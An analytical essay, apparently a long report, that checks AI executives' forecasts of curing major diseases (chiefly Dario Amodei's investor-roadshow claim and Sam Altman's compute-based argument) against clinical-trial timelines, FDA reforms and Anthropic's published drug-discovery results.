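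Participants receive nine monthly infusions of donanemab or a placebo. Researchers then test their memory and daily functioning every six months, and count a decline only if it appears in two tests in a row. The trial began in August 2021, and its registration, *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, lists November 2027 as the expected date for the main results. This single trial would therefore take more than six years to produce them, even though the drug already existed when it began. An earlier trial of another antibody, solanezumab, followed people for 240 weeks and found no benefit.

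A better drug would shorten the trial, but by less than the formula implies. The formula holds only if the drug cuts the event rate by the same proportion from the first day. In Alzheimer's, the people who decline in the first year or two probably have damage that no preventive drug can undo, so about as many people may decline early on the drug as on the placebo. If a drug did nothing for two years and then stopped every new case, the trial would still have to run for more than two years. Starting treatment before amyloid appears might work best, but symptoms would then take longer than Amodei's decade to appear.

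Even in people who already have symptoms, a drug's full benefit can take a long time to appear. Diranersen targets tau, another Alzheimer's protein. In a phase 2 trial, patients on the 60 mg dose had declined 26% less than the placebo group after 76 weeks and 38% less after 96 weeks (Volpe, 2026, *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*). The gap at 96 weeks was 1.09 points on an 18-point scale.

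A reader replying at Asimov Press defends Amodei by arguing that if a drug made every patient with a chronic disease perfectly healthy within a few months, nobody would need a 15-year study. This is convincing for people who are visibly ill. But in a prevention trial everyone feels healthy at the start, and most people on the placebo still do a few months later, so even a perfect drug would show little difference by then.

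Trials could avoid the wait by using a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test that reliably predicts dementia. AI could help find one. But to show that a drug's effect on the test predicts its effect on the disease, researchers need trials that measured both, and no drug has yet prevented Alzheimer's in a trial. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis, even though the trial data already existed, scattered among companies. Amodei sees the same need in ageing research, where he thinks reliable biological markers may be the most important missing tool.

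### Counting back from November 2036

Amodei told investors in November 2026 that four groups of diseases would be relics of the past in "less than a decade", or by November 2036. The longer human trials and review take, the earlier the drugs must enter trials to meet that date.

Brown and colleagues found a median of 8.3 years from the first human study to US approval for drugs approved between 2010 and 2020. Smith and colleagues found a median of about eight years for approvals worldwide between 2020 and 2024, excluding Covid products as exceptional. The fastest tenth of cancer drugs took less than about 4.9 years. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers, puts the industry's median at 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 years in 2024 according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). These figures vary with the mix of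 drugs and the method, and IQVIA had earlier given 9.3 years for 2024.

| Pace | First human dose to approval | Latest start for approval by November 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry median in 2025 | 10 years | November 2026 |
| Median US approval, 2010–2020 | 8.3 years | July 2028 |
| Fastest tenth of cancer drugs | 4.9 years | December 2031 |
| Imatinib | 2.9 years | December 2033 |
| Amodei's essay | 1 year | November 2035 |

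All these dates are generous, because approving a drug does not immediately eliminate the disease. They also make Hassabis's forecast look harder to meet. The end-of-2028 cutoff for starting trials within his decade assumed that trials and review take six or seven years. If they take 8.3 years, the cutoff moves to around the end of 2026, and Isomorphic has not announced a first trial.

Amodei's estimate in June 2026 implied that powerful AI would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. At the 8.3-year pace, it would then have at most about a year to work out what causes these diseases and design the drugs. At imatinib's pace, it would have more than five years, enough for two full attempts in a row. At the pace in his essay, it would have seven or more, so the forecast depends heavily on whether he is right about trials.

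Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI has not yet made trials faster overall, though small companies that use it have a higher phase 1 success rate. Dave Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, responded to Amodei's prediction by calling "randomized human proof" the "long pole in the tent", meaning the slowest part of the job (Marcus, 2026, *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*).

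### New rules in the United States

In 2025, the FDA announced vouchers for drugs it considers a national priority, promising to review those drugs in under 60 days, according to IntuitionLabs. The median review took 11.7 months in 2024, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*, so a voucher could shorten a review by about ten months.

In February 2026 the FDA said it would normally ask for one main trial rather than two (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). BioPharma Dive notes that a 1997 change in the law had already let many drugs reach the market on one trial. The new rule matters most for common diseases, such as heart disease. But companies often run their two trials at the same time, so dropping one may save more money than time.

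The plan with the most potential is the FDA's for "real-time" trials, announced in April 2026. Companies now usually stop after each phase to analyse the results and prepare the next. The agency says that letting regulators see key results as they come in could shorten or remove that pause. Its chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, put the possible saving at "months, if not years", according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026). IQVIA (2025) reported that the pauses typically added 17 months in 2024. They grew by three months in 2025, so "years" looks optimistic. The scheme is also still at the pilot stage.

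Another pilot, announced in mid-2026, would shorten the time between identifying a drug and first giving it to a person, according to RAPS. Australia already lets most early trials begin once an ethics committee approves them, without a separate review by the regulator. Teslo says, based on informal interviews with people in the industry, that trials there can start dosing patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

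A drug that got the full benefit of both the voucher and real-time trials would be approved about 30 months sooner, with ten months saved from the review and 20 from the pauses. A ten-year process would take about seven and a half years, so it could start as late as May 2029, rather than November 2026, and still end in approval by November 2036. Most of the remaining time is spent recruiting patients, treating them and waiting for results. Recruitment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. AI may help match patients to trials, and people might rush to join a trial of a drug that plainly worked, but participants would still have to take the drug long enough to show that it was safe.

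## Dario Amodei in 2025 and 2026: the prediction put to investors

Before his 2024 essay, Amodei talked about curing disease without giving a date. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Logan Bartlett that curing cancer, extending lifespans and solving mental illness might sound utopian, but that AI could do all three if people avoided the dangers. He put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%.

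In the most hopeful case in Amodei's essay, the compressed 21st century would be complete 7 to 12 years after he wrote, between October 2031 and October 2036.

### Davos and *The Adolescence of Technology*

At Davos in January 2025, Amodei guessed that AI could bring 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, if people "really get this AI stuff right". He left out the lower end of the essay's range, 50 years, and repeated its forecast of a doubled lifespan. That week he also said he expected AI to be better than almost all people at almost everything by around 2027. Listeners who heard both the biology and 2027 forecasts could count from 2027 and expect the biology result between 2032 and 2037. Without the 2027 forecast, they would probably count from the speech and expect it between January 2030 and January 2035.

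A year later he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. It presents medical advances mainly as what people stand to gain if they get through those dangers, and one of his main worries is that the same skill in biology could help someone make a weapon. He thought powerful AI might be only one to two years away, though it could be considerably further off. Adding five to ten years to the one-to-two-year estimate gives 2032 to 2038.

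In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel soon afterwards, Amodei again drew the essay's distinction between inventing a cure and getting it to everyone, using polio as his example. The distinction matters for what he later told investors, because a disease is a thing of the past only once the cure has reached nearly everyone who needs it.

### The August post and the September restatement

On 15 August 2026, Amodei wrote on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet kept their big promises to benefit the world. He wrote that the claim that AI will cure cancer was by then "more a cliché than it is inspiring", and that most people thought it deceptive. He added, "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He still kept his forecast of five to ten years, which from that date means August 2031 to August 2036.

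Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, notes that Anthropic was then weeks from a stock market listing whose price depended almost entirely on what its technology would do in future. The article also reports two objections. An OpenAI employee replied that drug companies regularly produce medical advances yet remain among the least trusted businesses, because people also care about prices, access and lobbying. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, argued that the way forward was to make AI widely available. Both doubted that fulfilling the medical forecast would win the public's trust, the subject of the post, but neither disputed the forecast itself.

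Five weeks later, when Anthropic announced the enzyme system that Claude had found, Amodei predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, according to Mion. That moved the predicted range one month later, to between September 2031 and September 2036.

### The roadshow video and the founders' letter

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October and began marketing them on 10 November with a roadshow video, a recorded presentation for prospective shareholders. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) gives its length as about 42 minutes. Most of the attention went to Amodei's prediction that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

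That sets a deadline of November 2036. As EconoTimes pointed out, it also goes further than the essay, which had a separate, more modest aim for each condition. "Relics" is closest in meaning to elimination, which for Alzheimer's goes far beyond the essay's aim. People typically live four to eight years after a diagnosis. Even if a perfect preventive drug reached everyone at the start of 2033, many people who already had the disease would still be living with it in late 2036.

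Anthropic's seven co-founders were more careful in their letter to investors, which the company published with its filing. They wrote that AI would speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia. They also wrote that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach "if managed well". *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) reproduces both passages, neither of which gives a date.

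The lists of diseases also differ. Both include cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease. The founders added rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases, whereas Amodei added mental illness, for which the past record is much less encouraging.

A company has legal reasons to write "potentially". A 1995 US law protects many corporate forecasts from shareholder lawsuits if the company attaches suitable warnings, but it does not cover initial public offerings. Saying "I think" may give Amodei some protection, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis.

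*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that it listed Amodei's own reputation among the risks to the business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company was playing the danger down, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and was trying to sound as much like a normal company as it could. In the video, Amodei argued that the company that "gets the risks right" will earn society's permission to deliver the benefits.

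### How the wording hardened around 2036

| When and where | What he predicted | Conditions and hedges | Implied deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, podcast | AI could cure cancer and solve mental illness | If people avoid the dangers | None |
| October 2024, essay | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years | After powerful AI, perhaps in 2026; if "everything goes right" | 2031 to 2036 |
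| January 2025, Davos | 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years | A guess; if people get AI right | 2032 to 2037, counting from 2027 |
| January 2026, essay | Powerful AI perhaps 1 to 2 years away | It could take considerably longer | 2032 to 2038, adding 5 to 10 years |
| August 2026, X | Cures in 5 to 10 years | AI companies have not yet delivered | 2031 to 2036 |
| September 2026, press | Most diseases cured in 5 to 10 years | AI "could help" | 2031 to 2036 |
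| November 2026, video | Four groups of diseases become relics | "I think" | Before November 2036 |

Amodei has hardly moved his final date in two years. This counts in his favour, because forecasters who are losing confidence often push their dates back each time they speak.

In the 2024 essay, 2036 was the latest date in the most hopeful case, in which powerful AI arrived almost at once. In the video, it became the latest date he allowed for any of the four groups of diseases. When he wrote at length about powerful AI in January and June 2026, his estimates allowed for 2038, and he said it could take longer. His shorter statements to the public and to investors left out those extra years. The video's one condition, "if we do this right", did not apply to the sentence with the deadline.

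### Had powerful AI arrived by late 2026?

If powerful AI had arrived by November 2026, the video's prediction would be consistent with the essay's, because ten years from then is November 2036. AI had met some parts of Amodei's definition of powerful AI more clearly than others.

| Part of the definition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | A strong case in mathematics and programming, but not shown in biology |
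| Does whatever a person can do through a computer | Largely |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Yes for hours; for weeks, mainly on well-defined tasks |
| Directs experiments and controls laboratory equipment | It can help to direct them, but people still do most of the laboratory work |
| Runs in millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times faster than a person | Probably, for tasks that involve only a computer |

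The best evidence on the second and third parts comes from small companies working with Anthropic. *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, a Chinese account of Anthropic's drug work by 龙, describes how Cody Tranbarger, who ran the one-person biotechnology company Mithril Medicine, used Claude to coordinate contracts, deliveries and experiments with 11 outside laboratories. At Divergence Labs, which is developing a drug for food allergies, Claude turned the company's goal into a detailed plan and spent about a month producing some 35,000 antibody designs with little human help. A capable human assistant and a capable protein designer would each have needed far longer for parts of this work. In both cases, though, people had already chosen the disease and the kind of drug.

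The first part matters most for medicine and has the weakest evidence. A Nobel laureate in medicine has usually explained something important about how the body works. The enzyme system in viruses, Claude's most publicised discovery, still has no known function. AI may well be better than any laureate at reading papers and designing proteins, but nobody has yet shown that it is better at working out what causes a disease.

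In June 2026 Amodei still thought powerful AI was a year or two away. Progress since then may have changed his mind, but he did not say so in his remark about the four diseases. If his June estimate is right, his prediction in the video leaves powerful AI between eight and nine and a half years to cure them. That is consistent with the essay's range of five to ten years, but he has ruled out the slowest part of that range without giving a reason.

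The definition also makes the change look more sudden than it will probably be. AI is already doing some of a biologist's work, so progress could speed up before a system meets every part of the definition. The five to ten years may therefore start gradually, which would make Amodei's deadline a little easier to meet but the forecast even harder to check.

### The objections from medicine and industry

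The clip spread mainly through a post on X that had 2.45 million views by the time Marcus reproduced it two days later. The post's caption said the four diseases "will be cured", and many critics responded to that wording, which was not Amodei's. The caption was hardly unfair to him. His word "relics" is, if anything, the bolder claim, because a disease could become curable and still be common.

Much of the criticism was about the timeline. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about AI in medicine, said curing all these diseases in ten years was "impossible". Karl Lauterbach, a physician and former German health minister, used the same word about cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness, according to Constantin. Rod Wong, a doctor who described himself as an AI bull, expects development to get much faster but objected that drug makers cannot skip certain steps, such as mouse experiments and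 setting up manufacturing. These objections are strong if new drugs take as long to test as past ones did. Amodei answers that a drug with a very large effect needs much less testing. This is partly true, but less so for prevention and for drugs that people take for years.

Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer-drug company, thought it realistic that advanced cancer would become a chronic illness, as HIV has. That would be one of the great achievements in the history of medicine, but by the definitions used here it is treatment, not a cure. More people would be living with cancer than now, because fewer would die of it.

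Other critics thought biologists know too little. Dave Ricks of Eli Lilly wrote, "The map of biology is still largely a blank page." He called Amodei's outcome amazing but unlikely and expected progress to be "steady and incremental". Rich Law, another critic on X, said data exist for under 1% of biology and thought AI would probably yield a few better drugs slightly faster. He gave no source for the figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it. When Anthropic (2026) announced two research partnerships in February, it wrote instead that biologists were producing data on an unprecedented scale and that the bottleneck was turning the data into reliable insights. Both views can be true, because laboratories can read the genes of millions of single cells and still not know how to reverse Alzheimer's in a living brain.

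Ricks's view carries weight because his company, Lilly, would benefit from faster drug discovery and has invested in it. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* reports that Lilly had just committed up to $2.75 billion to a wider deal with Insilico, the maker of rentosertib. But Lilly also benefits if people believe that drug development is slow, expensive and best left to large drug companies.

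Jeff Leiden is executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, which co-developed the CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease. He told the Wall Street Journal that his company had tested about 50 AI companies against a database of 10,000 drug compounds, and that none had produced a working drug on its own. Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*, puts Leiden's verdict, "complete BS", alongside Amodei's forecast, but Leiden was responding to a different claim, that AI could cure 90% of human diseases within seven years. His test is a useful check on what drug-design companies tell their customers, but it is much weaker evidence about Amodei's forecast, which has always depended on an AI that does not exist yet.

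Some of the sharpest replies concerned mental illness. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, called the idea of curing it that quickly "absolute fantasy". Doctors diagnose mental illnesses mostly from symptoms, and two people with the same diagnosis may have quite different disorders. Researchers looking for a cure would first have to find out how many diseases each diagnosis covers. Poverty, loneliness and trauma, which no drug can remove, also contribute to many cases.

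Few of the critics said what they would expect if powerful AI did arrive in 2027. Amodei is partly to blame, because he left powerful AI out of his sentence. That made it sound like a forecast about the tools drug companies already have, and the critics judged it as one.

### The Theranos comparison

Marcus wrote that Amodei's promises would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush, and several others also compared him to Holmes. She founded Theranos, which promised to run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood, and a jury convicted her in 2022 of defrauding investors. The journalist Charlotte Alter asked how Amodei's statement was meaningfully different from Holmes's claims, since both had used hopeful language about what might one day be possible.

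The main difference is that Holmes deceived investors about what her machines could already do, while Amodei made a prediction, which can be badly wrong without being fraudulent. Theranos secretly ran most of its tests on other companies' equipment. According to Ramesh, Anthropic acknowledged two weeks before the video that most of its drug work was preclinical. Anthropic also sells software that customers can try for themselves, and Theranos had no comparable product.

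The comparison is fairer as a warning about incentives. Amodei made his boldest medical claim while selling shares, to people who mostly cannot judge it, and it will be years before anyone can prove him wrong. Rami Elghandour, a biotechnology executive, said that putting the claim in a pitch to investors reeked of desperation, according to TechSpot. Desperation seems unlikely, since Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first suggested (Singh, 2026, *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*). The sale was worth about $81 billion and valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. Amodei probably believes the claim, because he had said much the same thing two years earlier, with no shares on offer.

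Amodei's defenders mostly did not defend his deadline. Manton Reece, a software developer and blogger, said the argument that safety earns a company society's trust was the most compelling justification he had seen for Anthropic's approach. But in *Disease relics*, Reece (2026) doubted that it would work, because too much gloom could lead people to distrust every AI company. Turner, who had written about the filing two weeks before the video, thought it fine to doubt some of the company's claims but urged readers to take seriously what it was asking investors to believe.

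### What Amodei and his company say in reply

Anthropic's founders make the company's public case in a letter, arguing that cures are within reach and describing the company's work with drug makers. Amodei returned to the subject on 19 November, just before the Nasdaq opening bell, when he spoke about his father, Riccardo, who died of a disease that doctors soon afterwards learned to cure in about 95% of cases. In an earlier interview, he had said that this advance came three or four years after his father's death.

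The story explains his impatience better than any argument in the essay. It also supports a more modest claim than the one in the video. If AI brings a cure forward by three or four years, it saves everyone who would have died in between, which matters a great deal even if no disease has disappeared by 2036. Singh suggests judging Anthropic by how much sooner it can help scientists find cures.

The company also has commercial reasons to be in medicine. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* (2026) describes curing disease as part of Anthropic's plan for growth and profit after the listing. Mowshowitz instead reads the filing as a business plan centered on using AI to build better AI. Both readings can be right if Anthropic expects the better AI to find the cures, as Amodei argued in the 2024 essay.

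Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's work in biology, has been more cautious than its chief executive. He said in October 2025 that AI could not speed up clinical trials, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). He told Tech Brew (2025) that it was "too early to call it" on whether AI was improving drug discovery as people had hoped, because the first AI-designed drugs were only entering early trials. He was talking about the AI of the time, so he did not contradict the essay. But a year later, those trials had still not progressed far enough to tell.

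### Anthropic's work in biology

Anthropic first sold Claude to life scientists as an assistant. In a demonstration in October 2025, a scientist used it to compare two dosing plans for a new drug and write a report for regulators in minutes, a job that normally takes several days. In February 2026, the company announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, two large American funders of basic research. In *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, Goldman (2026) reports that Anthropic's Jonah Cool linked this work to the compressed 21st century. Anthropic later bought a biotechnology start-up, Coefficient Bio, for $400 million.

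Anthropic then began to look for drugs itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that the company chose neglected diseases, which drug companies consider unprofitable, and that it expects to build better tools by doing this work itself. At the same event, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, described using Claude Science, Anthropic's product for scientists, to spot within minutes a viral contamination that his team had missed for a year. *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk agreed in September to use Claude Science too.

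The strongest technical result is in protein design. Anthropic asked Claude to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 15 targets. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs and found working binders for 14 of them. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that for at least four targets, the binders attached as tightly as the best previously known ones or more tightly. The outside testing makes this better evidence than a company's own tests, and the designs came from general-purpose models. However, AI was already good at tasks like this, where results can be measured quickly and clearly.

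On 27 October, the day after the filing, Anthropic described its work with six partners in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026). The table gives the main results reported there.

| Partner | What Claude did | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Generate Biomedicines | Redesigned part of the genetic instructions for a CAR-T therapy against solid tumours | One design about 70% shorter, with about ten times as many receptors on the immune cells |
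| Divergence Labs | Designed antibodies for food allergy | Three did better than the standard drug in early screening |
| BigHat Biosciences | Helped to improve drug molecules over about ten weeks and 1,010 variants | Binding more than ten times stronger |
| Enveda | Checked manufacturing documents and drafted regulatory ones | Review time down from over 25 hours to under three |
| The Column Group | Assessed possible drug targets | 45 pairings of target and disease assessed |
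| Bristol Myers Squibb | Analysed trial plans and the chances of success | A first analysis from one prompt, in place of several days' work |

The results are impressive for a few months' work, but summaries can make them sound closer to clinical use than they are. Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, describes the CAR-T result as a tenfold boost in cell activity, but the tenfold increase was in the number of receptors, the molecules an immune cell uses to recognise a tumour. The cells did kill tumour cells more effectively in the laboratory, though the reports do not give a tenfold figure for that improvement. Many CAR-T designs that worked well in a dish have failed against solid tumours, partly because the cells struggle to get inside a tumour and survive there.

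According to Enveda's figures, in a test on 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and 7 that they had missed. It also took four hours to draft a regulatory document that usually takes people about three months. Saving all three months would shorten a ten-year drug development process by 2.5%. Several such savings would add up, and chemists who spent up to three-quarters of their time on documents could return to chemistry, but reducing paperwork alone would not shorten the process from ten years to three.

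The work for the Column Group and Bristol Myers Squibb matters more for Amodei's prediction, because it concerns which target to choose and how likely a drug is to succeed in patients, where most drugs fail. So far it has produced assessments, and nobody will know how good they are until the trial results are in. None of the six case studies was devoted to Alzheimer's, heart disease or mental illness.

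The drug programmes that Anthropic has described in most detail came with Mithril Medicine, which it bought from Tranbarger. They are for two rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, in which muscles waste away. With Claude's help, Tranbarger took a possible treatment for one of them from an idea to experiments in mice in under 18 months, which is fast for one person. The early results were encouraging.

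If all goes well, Anthropic expects to be ready for a first human trial in late 2028 at the earliest. If the treatment then took 8.3 years, the median for recent US approvals, it would reach the market in early 2037, a few months after the deadline Amodei gave investors. If it moved as fast as imatinib, it would arrive in late 2031, and regulators sometimes move that quickly for rare and fatal childhood diseases.

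## Sam Altman: cures as a return on computing power

Altman usually links cures to how much computing power companies like his can build, whereas Amodei's forecast depends on how capable AI becomes. Altman has often mentioned cures when arguing for more computing power. His background is in start-ups and investing, and in a CNN clip, *OpenAI's Sam Altman trusts AI will treat most diseases by 2035* (2026), he tells the journalist Kara Swisher that this kind of research is "way out of my field of expertise", so he mostly goes by what biologists and drug companies say.

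### From the Senate to the White House

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI was building tools that could one day help with problems "like climate change and curing cancer". He said its systems could not do this yet and gave no date. According to Prakash (2023), he had already personally invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a company that hopes to add ten years to healthy human life.

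In March 2024 Altman said that computing power would be "the currency of the future", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. That September he warned in his essay *The Intelligence Age* that AI would become mostly a tool for rich people unless companies built enough chips and power supply. He thought superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, might arrive in "a few thousand days". If that means 2,000 to 4,000 days, it would arrive between March 2030 and September 2035. He promised better health care and help with arranging it, but did not promise cures.

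He was much bolder at the White House on 21 January 2025, when President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build data centres. The partners would spend $100 billion at first and $500 billion over four years, according to The Daily Beast. PBS reports that the project dated from 2024 and that building had already begun. Altman predicted astonishingly fast cures for "this cancer and that one — and heart disease", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says Joint AI Venture With Oracle And SoftBank Will Cure Cancer*, whose headline goes further than he did. He also predicted cures at "an unprecedented rate", but doctors have cured so few chronic diseases that a handful of cures in a decade might meet that standard.

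Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, described a cancer vaccine tailored to each patient. A blood test would find the cancer early from tumour fragments. A laboratory would then read the tumour's genes, and AI would help design a vaccine that trains the patient's immune system to attack that tumour. "You can make that mRNA vaccine robotically using AI in about 48 hours," he said (The Federalist, 2025), but he gave no date for any of this.

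Each part of Ellison's plan exists in some form, but none works as well as he implied. Small tumours shed little DNA into the blood, and in a 2021 study a leading blood test, Galleri, detected only about 17% of cancers at the earliest stage. Moderna and Merck have tested personalised mRNA vaccines in melanoma, a skin cancer. In a phase 2 trial of 157 patients who had already had surgery, adding the vaccine to an immunotherapy drug cut the risk of relapse or death by about 44%. The treatment is promising, but some patients still relapsed, and each vaccine took weeks to make. Making it in 48 hours would help patients whose cancer is growing fast, but researchers would still need years to find out whether it prevents relapses.

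### Where the year 2035 came from

Altman's only dated forecast about disease in general came in August 2025, in an interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram. She asked him to imagine the dean of Stanford's medical school describing what AI was doing for health. She suggested the year 2035, just as the interviewer supplied the date for Hassabis on 60 Minutes. Altman answered that by then AI tools should be able to "cure a significant number or at least treat a significant number of diseases", according to The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next* (2025). Earlier in the interview, he had said that ten years ahead was too far to imagine.

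The forecast changed as other people repeated it. Swisher described it to Altman as a claim that AI would cure, or at least treat, "most diseases" by 2035. He replied, "Yeah. Treat, mitigate, something like that." He accepted her "most", which is stronger than "a significant number", but dropped the word "cure". According to Athletech News, the trailer for her series presents the forecast as a claim that AI will cure most diseases by 2035.

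CNN posted the clip in May 2026, but Altman must have recorded the interview in 2025, probably within weeks of talking to Abram. He says in it that ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, is "coming up on three years old". The series the clip comes from, CNN's *Kara Swisher Wants to Live Forever* (2026), has a 2025 copyright date.

Swisher then objected that getting a discovery into the clinic takes a long time, and added that scientists know little about human biology. Altman answered only the second point, saying that an intelligence a thousand or a million times greater than ours might figure out how biology works and explain it to us.

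In October 2025, Altman told the publisher Mathias Döpfner that he could not really imagine living forever. According to Windows Central, he associated that possibility with a time when people "could truly cure all diseases", but he did not say when that would be.

### What ten gigawatts means

In *Abundant Intelligence*, a post on his blog, Altman (2025) wrote, "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure ..." He added that the same ten gigawatts might instead provide a personal tutor for every student on earth. He argued that if computing power was scarce, people would have to choose between the two, and since nobody wanted to, "let's go build". He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, a goal that Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman* (2025) also quotes.

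A gigawatt is a billion watts of electrical power. It measures how much electricity a data centre draws, and only indirectly how much computing it does. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has said that ten gigawatts would run four to five million of its AI chips. Newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity, so ten gigawatts will power more computing in 2028 than it did in 2025. Altman also didn't say how long the computers would have to run, and running them for a year does 365 times as much computing as running them for a day.

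The day before the post, OpenAI and Nvidia had announced a plan for at least ten gigawatts of data centres, so the figure probably came from that plan rather than from an estimate of what curing cancer would take.

The best guide to the cost is a one-gigawatt campus in Saline Township, Michigan, that Oracle and OpenAI will use. Bridge Michigan reports a total cost of $56 billion. Most of that is for equipment, which Oracle's co-chief executive expects to cost $30 billion to $40 billion, according to Planet Detroit.

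| Computing power | Where the figure comes from | Cost at the Barn's price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | The Barn | $56 billion |
| 10 gigawatts | Altman's "maybe" for cancer | $560 billion |
| 52 gigawatts a year | His factory, at one gigawatt a week | $2.9 trillion a year |

Running 52 gigawatts of computers continuously would take about 11% of the electricity the United States now uses, and the factory would add that much again every year.

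Ten gigawatts is much closer. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. If it kept tripling each year, it would pass ten gigawatts in 2027. Because Altman said "maybe", his prediction would not be wrong if cancer remained uncured then.

At the groundbreaking on 1 June 2026, Altman said of the Barn, "This could very well turn into the site where cancer gets cured." WXYZ, a Detroit television station, reported the remark alongside residents' views, including one resident's doubt that anybody was for the project "except for the companies". OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026) gives the campus's size as one gigawatt, a tenth of what Altman had suggested for cancer about eight months earlier. Better chips would make up some of the difference,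 but he probably did not mean either remark as a calculation.

### From computing power to a cure

Altman has never set out the whole argument in one place, but his interviews suggest three steps:

1. More computing power produces more capable AI.
2. More capable AI makes scientific discoveries.
3. Those discoveries become cures.

The first step has the most evidence behind it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and a team at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls steadily as developers train it with more computing power:

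error ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

By this formula, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Gains of this size have accompanied large improvements in what models can do. Developers have also found better methods, which have brought faster progress than the formula alone would predict, so gigawatts are only a rough guide to how capable the AI will be. Altman told Abram that OpenAI had made GPT-4.5 too big to use easily, before realising that the same computing power produced better results when used to train models to reason.

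For the second step, Altman's evidence was AI's progress in mathematics. He told Abram that in about a year, AI had gone from solving problems that take an expert a few minutes to solving ones that take an hour and a half. A significant new theorem might take a thousand hours, he said, and to get there "we just need to keep scaling the models". AI has since proved him right about mathematics by settling famous open problems. But mathematicians can check a proof without laboratory experiments. Altman accepted that other sciences were different, and expected big discoveries in them to need new instruments and experiments because "the real world is slow and messy".

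He also described how a future model, GPT-8, might cure a particular cancer. In his scenario, the model reads everything available and asks a technician to run nine experiments. The technician waits two months for the cells to grow and reports the results. GPT-8 thinks again, asks for one more experiment and proposes a molecule to test in mice. "Try human studies," Altman continued. "Okay, great, it worked." The model then explains how to get the drug past the FDA.

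Altman's outline of how AI might do research is sensible, but the only duration it gives is a two-month wait for cells to grow, which more computing power would not shorten. More computing power could still save time if it led to a smarter model that needed fewer rounds of experiments. Altman also assumed success in human trials, where most drugs fail.

A better case for ten gigawatts is that it would let AI work on hundreds of cancers at once, while a company short of computing power might have to study them a few at a time. But research on each cancer would still need its own technicians, mice and patients. Governments and companies would have to expand laboratories and trials as well as data centres, though Altman asks only for data centres in his post.

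His comparison with tutoring has a similar problem. Tutoring needs little besides computing power, but it needs that power every day for as long as there are students. Finding a cure would also need laboratories, but the computers would be free for other work once someone found it. So if computing power were all OpenAI lacked, it could cure cancer first and then tutor everyone.

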